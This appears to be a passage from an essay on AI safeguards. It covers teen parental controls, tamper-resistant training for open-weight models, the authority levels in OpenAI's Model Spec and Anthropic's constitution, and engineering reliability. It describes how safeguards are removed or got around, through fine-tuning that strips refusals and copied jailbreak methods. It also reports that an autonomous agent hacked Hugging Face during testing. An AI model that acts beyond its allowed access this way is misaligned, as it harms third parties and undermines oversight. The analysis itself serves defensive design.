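OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and turn off some features. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notification, so the control is partly tamper-evident. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from signals such as the times of day when they are active. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations in November 2025.

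Setting an age-estimation system to flag fewer adults by mistake also makes it miss more children. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users are under 18, and the system identifies 90 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the adults, or 45 people. A third of the people it flags are then adults, who must prove their age or accept a service designed for teenagers.

Soon after ChatGPT's parental controls appeared, a Washington Post columnist reported getting around them in about five minutes. OpenAI had warned that they were not foolproof. One adult's test shows that the controls were easy to avoid, but not how many teenagers avoid them. A teenager may want privacy from a parent more than any feature, so a control that reports to parents can be a reason to leave.

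Britain provides some evidence from outside AI. After websites had to introduce age checks for pornography in July 2025, use of apps that can disguise a person's location rose sharply, then partly fell back. Many of those users were probably adults who did not want to identify themselves, so the rise is a poor measure of evasion by children. A better study would ask the same teenagers about all the chatbots they use, before and after one of those chatbots introduces an age check.

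### Safeguards inside open-weight models

The restrictions described so far depend on someone controlling the user's access to the model. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time its experts needed to get past some hosted models' safeguards had risen from minutes to hours, but that they had still found a way past every system they tested.

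A user of an open-weight model has a complete copy of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in those numbers along with everything else it has learned. Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes the weights. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as making a model better at legal work, but it can also remove the refusals. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that conventional safeguards break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps.

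They tried to make the safeguards survive hundreds of steps. Their method, called TAR, starts with a model that already has a conventional safeguard and then repeats a cycle:

1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model to recover the dangerous knowledge.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same sort of attack would work less well, while preserving its other abilities.

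The adjustment minimises a total of two penalties,

λ₁ × (average success of the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability),

where the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters. The way of measuring an attack's success turned out to be crucial. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They got better results on dangerous knowledge by rewarding the model for remaining as uncertain as possible about its answers throughout the attack.

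Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 26 fine-tuning attacks. They used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related subjects, on which guessing would score an average of 25 per cent.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge after attack, no defence | Dangerous knowledge after attack, TAR | General knowledge before attack, no defence | General knowledge before attack, TAR |
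|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, the TAR-protected model's scores on dangerous subjects were close to guessing in chemistry and cyber security, and about ten points above guessing in biosecurity. Other defences let attackers recover far more. With the best of them on biosecurity, the model scored 61.3 per cent. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 7 to 13 percentage points, even before any attack. Both honest and dishonest users therefore have a good reason to download a different model, which makes the protection worth much less if a comparable model without it is freely available.

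The tests also assumed an attacker with a limited budget. Someone able to spend a large part of what it cost to train the model could train one without safeguards, which no tamper-resistant training can prevent. TAR was designed to resist changes to the weights, not prompts meant to get around the model's refusals.

### What later tests found

In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) compared TAR with other defences and with ordinary models. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps to recover dangerous biological knowledge and tested it every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied the model's safety (the share of dangerous questions it got wrong) by its capability (the share of general questions it got right), then averaged the results over the attack. A model with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.5 throughout would score 0.35.

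TAR came last of 11 models whether its score was 0.145, as in the paper's table, or 0.161, as in the paper's text. An ordinary Llama model scored 0.316. TAR's average safety was very high, at 0.917, but its capability was only 0.144.

Those averages suggest that the model had largely stopped working. Guessing among four answers would get 75 per cent of the dangerous questions wrong, but this model got nearly 92 per cent wrong, and it did worse than guessing on general questions too. It probably often failed to give a usable answer.

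Whether that counts as failure depends on when it happened. If the model worked until someone tampered with it and then collapsed, the defence, much like Ramsbottom's safety valve, gave the person who interfered less of what they wanted. Dahlgren and Muhamed's score penalises this collapse because it rewards models that stay useful during an attack. But the same collapse would be a serious fault if it also happened when an honest user fine-tuned the model for legal work. A model already badly damaged before the attack would be no use to anyone. An average over the whole attack does not show which of these happened.

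The other defences did little better than no defence. Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal workings during training to make its safeguards sturdier, scored 0.321, almost the same as the ordinary Llama model's 0.316. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also covers only one dangerous subject and one way of combining safety with capability, so it is too narrow to rank the defences reliably.

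Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully selected training data may explain its result. An attacker cannot uncover something a model never learned, but can still try to teach it to the model. Developers have to select the data before they train the model, and any other safeguard has to be ready before release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot fix a weak safeguard in their copies or take those copies back.

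## Which AI settings should users be able to change?

The developer of a hosted model can keep changing its safeguards after release and decides which of them customers may change. OpenAI divides up this authority in its published Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic does so in the constitution for its Claude models, and published a new version in January 2026.

### Who may change what

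OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. OpenAI (2025) described the levels in an earlier edition. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the latest edition with the previous one and found the hierarchy essentially unchanged.

| Who may change it | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
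|---|---|---|
| Nobody using the model | Root rules, such as no help with weapons of mass destruction | Hard constraints, such as no meaningful help with bioweapons attacks |
| Only the AI company | System rules, which can vary with the product or the user's age | Extra guidelines, for example on cybersecurity requests |
| A business customer | Developer-level defaults, and everything below them | Default behaviour, within Anthropic's limits |
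| A user | User-level defaults and guidelines, unless the business has restricted them | Whatever Anthropic and the business leave open |

The bioweapons example comes from Fortune (2026). Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators". Under the constitution, operators can give users more freedom, but no more than they have themselves. Operators also can't stop Claude from telling users what it can't help with, which lets those users look for help elsewhere.

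OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude because it expects those that restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition is weak protection for employees, who usually have to use whichever tool their employer bought.

Of the two lowest levels in the Model Spec, users can change a user-level default only with an explicit instruction, but they can override a guideline with a hint. For example, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing.

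The latest revision, in October 2026, moved an important safeguard for agents from the root level to that user level, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. The safeguard, which OpenAI added in September 2025 according to its *Model Release Notes*, is a principle that the model should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. Mowshowitz regretted the move to user level, although he reported an AI model's assessment that it would make no practical difference, given what users could already do.

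Users can also set their own limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent booking a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. The agent must not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

### The case for locking settings at the provider

Both companies believe some settings should be locked. Anthropic uses hard constraints where it thinks the stakes are so high, or good exceptions so rare, that a fixed rule is worth the occasional bad result. A lock also protects people who have no say in the user's decision, such as the owner of a computer the user wants to break into. It still works when the user is tired, and nobody can trick users into switching off a setting they can't change.

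Mowshowitz would lock more than OpenAI does, and he thinks users should be able to lock settings against themselves. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model asks the user to confirm and places the order if they do. Mowshowitz wants the earlier instruction to be much harder to undo. A compulsory one-day wait might satisfy him, and a user who had sincerely changed their mind could still get the cake.

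The main objection is that the provider is not neutral. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, praises the constitution for being open about its rules but observes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. A company may lock a setting to protect its reputation, and users can't tell such a lock from one that prevents harm.

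### The case for leaving settings to users

OpenAI makes this case more fully than anyone else considered here, although it keeps its root rules. The 2025 edition compared AI to basic internet infrastructure, which many kinds of people use for many purposes. OpenAI therefore imposed root rules only where it thought they were necessary for all users, and preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. In March 2026 it described the result as a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults. A fixed rule covers requests for help making a bomb, while a user who wants the model to insult them for fun can override a default.

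The October revision extends this argument to the model's judgement. A model that secretly decides what a person "really" wants takes the decision away from them. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

Users also know things that the provider does not, such as whether a folder has a backup. Each interruption takes up their time, which Herley accused security experts of treating as if it had no value. The argument is weaker when other people bear the consequences of the user's choice, as when a truck owner removes the emission controls.

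### The case for verified need

Wybitul states the third position most clearly, proposing to match risky answers to users' credentials. OpenAI already does something like this in a few fields. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its Daybreak programme has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026 for approved defenders doing explicitly authorised security work. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work.

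GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a biology model OpenAI released in October, needs more than one approval, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI has to approve both the organisation and its authorised users, and approval for a related product, Rosalind Discovery, does not count. In company accounts, the model is also off by default during a two-week preview, until an administrator turns it on.

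The best argument for this approach, as in the virology example, is that a single rule for everyone either blocks people with a good reason or helps people with a bad one. The approach disadvantages people with no institution to vouch for them and anyone who has to wait. An approved list can also leave out people who should be on it, as Porto's apparently did with doctors who had ordered the genetic tests.

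### Five tests from the physical cases

Each position suits some settings better than others. The boilers, machines, hospitals and cars suggest five tests for deciding between them:

1. Who bears the harm? A driver who disabled the seat-belt interlock mainly risked their own life, but an altered diesel truck harms strangers. The more the harm falls on others, the stronger the case for a lock.
2. How often does a legitimate need arise? A careful engineer had no need to touch the lock-up valve. A machinist has to see the tool every time he sets it, and a lock that blocks him will not last.
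3. Can the harm be undone? A hospital can correct an entry in a record but not a fatal dose. The less reversible the harm, the less an institution can rely on finding it afterwards.
4. Can everyone copy one defeat? An actuator with a high-level code works in one switch, whereas a supervisor's password works for anyone who hears it.
5. Can the provider detect a defeat and revoke access? The maker of a saw never learns about the spare actuator, but a hospital can log an override and withdraw a login. Where this is possible, the provider can afford to open a setting and close it again for people who misuse it.

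Applied to three settings, the tests give these answers:

| Test | Approval before an agent deletes files | Refusal of advanced cyber requests | Limits on a teenager's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | The user, or others if the files are shared | Mostly strangers | Mostly the teenager |
| Legitimate need to change it? | Many times a day | Rare for most people, daily for security staff | Common for adults misjudged as teenagers, less so for teenagers |
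| Can the harm be undone? | Only if a copy exists | Often not | Sometimes not |
| Can everyone copy a defeat? | Yes, but each copy mostly affects its own user | Yes, and each copy can harm strangers | Yes, by giving a false age |
| Can the provider detect and revoke? | It can change the tool but not recover the file | Yes for hosted models, no for downloaded ones | Partly, because it often has to estimate age |

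### Approval before deleting files

The second test favours letting users switch approval off, and the third favours a lock. Some arithmetic shows how far reversibility can settle the conflict. If each prompt takes time *t*, a share *h* of the requests are harmful and the user catches a share *c* of those, the time spent for each harm prevented is

*t* ÷ (*h* × *c*).

With the earlier figures for permission prompts (one harmful request in 2,000, 15 seconds to read a prompt and two to click without reading), a careful reader who catches 95 per cent of harmful requests spends 8.8 hours per harm prevented. Someone who clicks by reflex and catches 13.6 per cent, like Anthropic's testers, spends 8.2 hours. Either way, the prompts are worthwhile only if a typical harmful deletion is worse than losing a working day.

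If the agent moves ordinary deletions to a recovery area and asks only about those it cannot reverse, and one in 100 of these is harmful, the careful reader spends about 26 minutes per harm prevented.

Users should be able to turn off approval for deletions they can reverse. Approval for permanent deletions should have a separate setting that the general auto-approval switch does not affect. This setting should be easy to turn off for one task and should turn back on automatically afterwards. If the files belong to an employer or a client, that party should be able to lock the setting.

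OpenAI's rules fit this fairly well. The user can waive the principle on side effects, but only explicitly. The October revision added a root rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a test or simulation, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. An agent therefore may not skip the precautions because it guesses that the files don't matter.

Even a limited approval can be too broad. In another of Clubic's examples, a user lets the agent pay a supplier's regular bills of under $5,000 without asking, but the agent still has to stop if there is a problem with the bank details. A user would want an exception like this but might not think to write it down.

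### Refusal of advanced cyber requests

Four of the five tests favour a lock for most users of a hosted model. But a lock would also block security staff, who need this help every day and whose work protects the same strangers the lock is meant to protect. Access based on verified need fits best, because it lets security staff get the help while keeping the lock for other users.

Approval as a defender should not unlock help with creating cyber weapons, because OpenAI's red lines rule that out, and the October revision left them unchanged. Anthropic lists cybersecurity among the subjects on which it may give Claude supplementary guidelines. Those guidelines seem a sensible place to address less extreme requests, because the boundary between repairing a weakness and exploiting it will move as models improve, and a company can revise a guideline more easily than a hard constraint.

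The tests address danger from users, but an AI system can also cause harm on its own. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions OpenAI's disclosure that an autonomous agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Rules about which customers may request an attack would not have prevented this hack.

### Limits on a teenager's account

The first test is misleading for teenagers. If the harm from a choice falls on the person making it, that is usually a reason to let them decide, but this reasoning assumes an adult. With a teenager, the question is how to divide the decision among the provider, the parents and the child.

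Under OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, the model should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent roleplay, dangerous activities and substance misuse. It should also refuse to help a teenager conceal harm, and encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult if there is a credible risk. The provider is right to prevent both the child and the parents from changing the most serious of these rules, since some parents are careless and a few are themselves a danger to the child. Parents are better placed to set hours of use. Older teenagers could reasonably control tone and memory themselves.

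These limits can also push teenagers to less safe services. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a teenager's risk of serious harm is 1 unit on a limited account, 4 on an ordinary one and 10 on a rival chatbot with no safeguards. If a share *d* of teenagers leave for the rival because of the limits, the average risk is (1 − *d*) + 10*d*, which reaches the ordinary account's 4 when *d* is one-third. If more than a third leave, the limits do more harm than good. A provider therefore shouldn't judge the limits only by what happens on its own service.

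There is little evidence on whether the limits work. GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles* criticizes OpenAI for publishing no test results specific to teenagers with the December update. It quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that without measurement "intentions are ultimately just words". GuardML also warns businesses not to rely on OpenAI's estimate of a user's age, because they cannot check how many children it misses.

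### When the tests disagree

The provider should first use the tests about victims and reversibility to decide whether a setting needs protection at all, because they show how much harm could result if someone defeats the control. It should then use the test about legitimate need to choose the form of protection. Because the tests serve different purposes, the provider shouldn't just count how many favour each side. If almost nobody needs an exception, the provider can lock the setting. If an identifiable group needs one, it can verify that group. If nearly everyone needs one, it should redesign the task, as with recoverable deletion.

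The copying and detection criteria show whether the chosen protection will last, and they can outweigh the other criteria. Even if every other criterion favors locking a setting, the developer can't enforce the lock if people can download the model.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

Once someone defeats a software control, others can often copy the method with almost no effort. If a lock on a saw takes eight hours to defeat, each operator has to spend eight hours on it. If someone spends eight hours finding a way past an AI system's refusals and 1,000 other people copy it, the average is about 29 seconds each. Doubling the time needed to find the method raises that average only to 58 seconds. An obstacle that would discourage a whole workshop therefore discourages only the first person online, unless each user needs a different method.

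Some AI users are determined attackers, unlike the machinists, who mostly wanted to get their work done. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers will not stop because the chatbot has become more convenient. The advice to reduce the motive first still applies to deletion prompts, but it does little to stop such an attacker.

Computer security has more experience with opponents of this kind. Drawing on it, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that training models to refuse has become a cat-and-mouse game. Developers patch the particular attack they have seen, and attackers move to a similar one that the patch does not cover. They recommend designing models for security from the beginning, much as Ramsbottom did with his valve.

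A hosted AI system has a large advantage over a boiler because its maker can monitor and repair it remotely. An AI company can change a safeguard for all its users on the same day, whereas the Treasury had to persuade inspectors in every river port when it wanted better alloy in the Evans guards. But the company can loosen a safeguard just as quickly, as OpenAI's change to the side-effects rule shows. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, which matters more when they confide in a chatbot than when they operate a saw.

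A locked rule in these documents is also weaker than an interlock on a machine, which cuts the power whatever the operator intends. A root rule is an instruction that OpenAI trains its models to follow, and the company says that current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. Denying everyone permission to change a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that models will follow it.

### Does high-reliability engineering transfer to AI?

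Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that AI safety should adopt the best practices of other engineering fields, including specifying in detail how a system should behave and which errors are acceptable. Byrnes (2026) replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that this cannot work today for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a company by itself. Byrnes researches AI safety and previously worked as a physicist alongside engineers who built parts for missiles and a space probe, though he does not claim to be an expert in their methods.

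Those engineers knew exactly what a part had to do and under what conditions. They understood how it worked well enough to predict its performance, and they tested those predictions by measuring the performance, not just by checking whether the part passed. Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that runs an innovative company, because much of its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of.

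He thinks a list of prohibitions would not solve this. An AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long it is, while an AI that reliably obeys the spirit would need only the rule "Don't do bad things." OpenAI sensibly asks its models to follow both letter and spirit, but that does not show that they will.

Byrnes regards the engineers' methods as the minimum for any real chance of success with advanced AI, and says that nobody yet knows how to apply them. The space probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's corona, and he thinks advanced AI will also have to work the first time it operates freely in the world.

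One reader objected that engineers could make AI reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting a particular type of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes answered that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail when driven fast in cold rain. He accepts that language models can be reliable in familiar situations, but says they are not robust in unfamiliar ones, since people can get past every model's safeguards.

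The exchange is mostly about future systems, but it also applies to today's settings. "Never permanently delete anything outside this folder" is close to the kind of requirement that Byrnes's former colleagues worked with. Engineers can state it exactly, have the operating system enforce it whatever the model does, and test it under attack. "Refuse advanced cyber requests" depends on the model or a classifier recognising what a request is for, so nobody can specify it as precisely. A provider can reasonably promise that the folder restriction will hold. It should assume that some people will get past the cyber restriction, and put more of its effort into detecting them and withdrawing their access.
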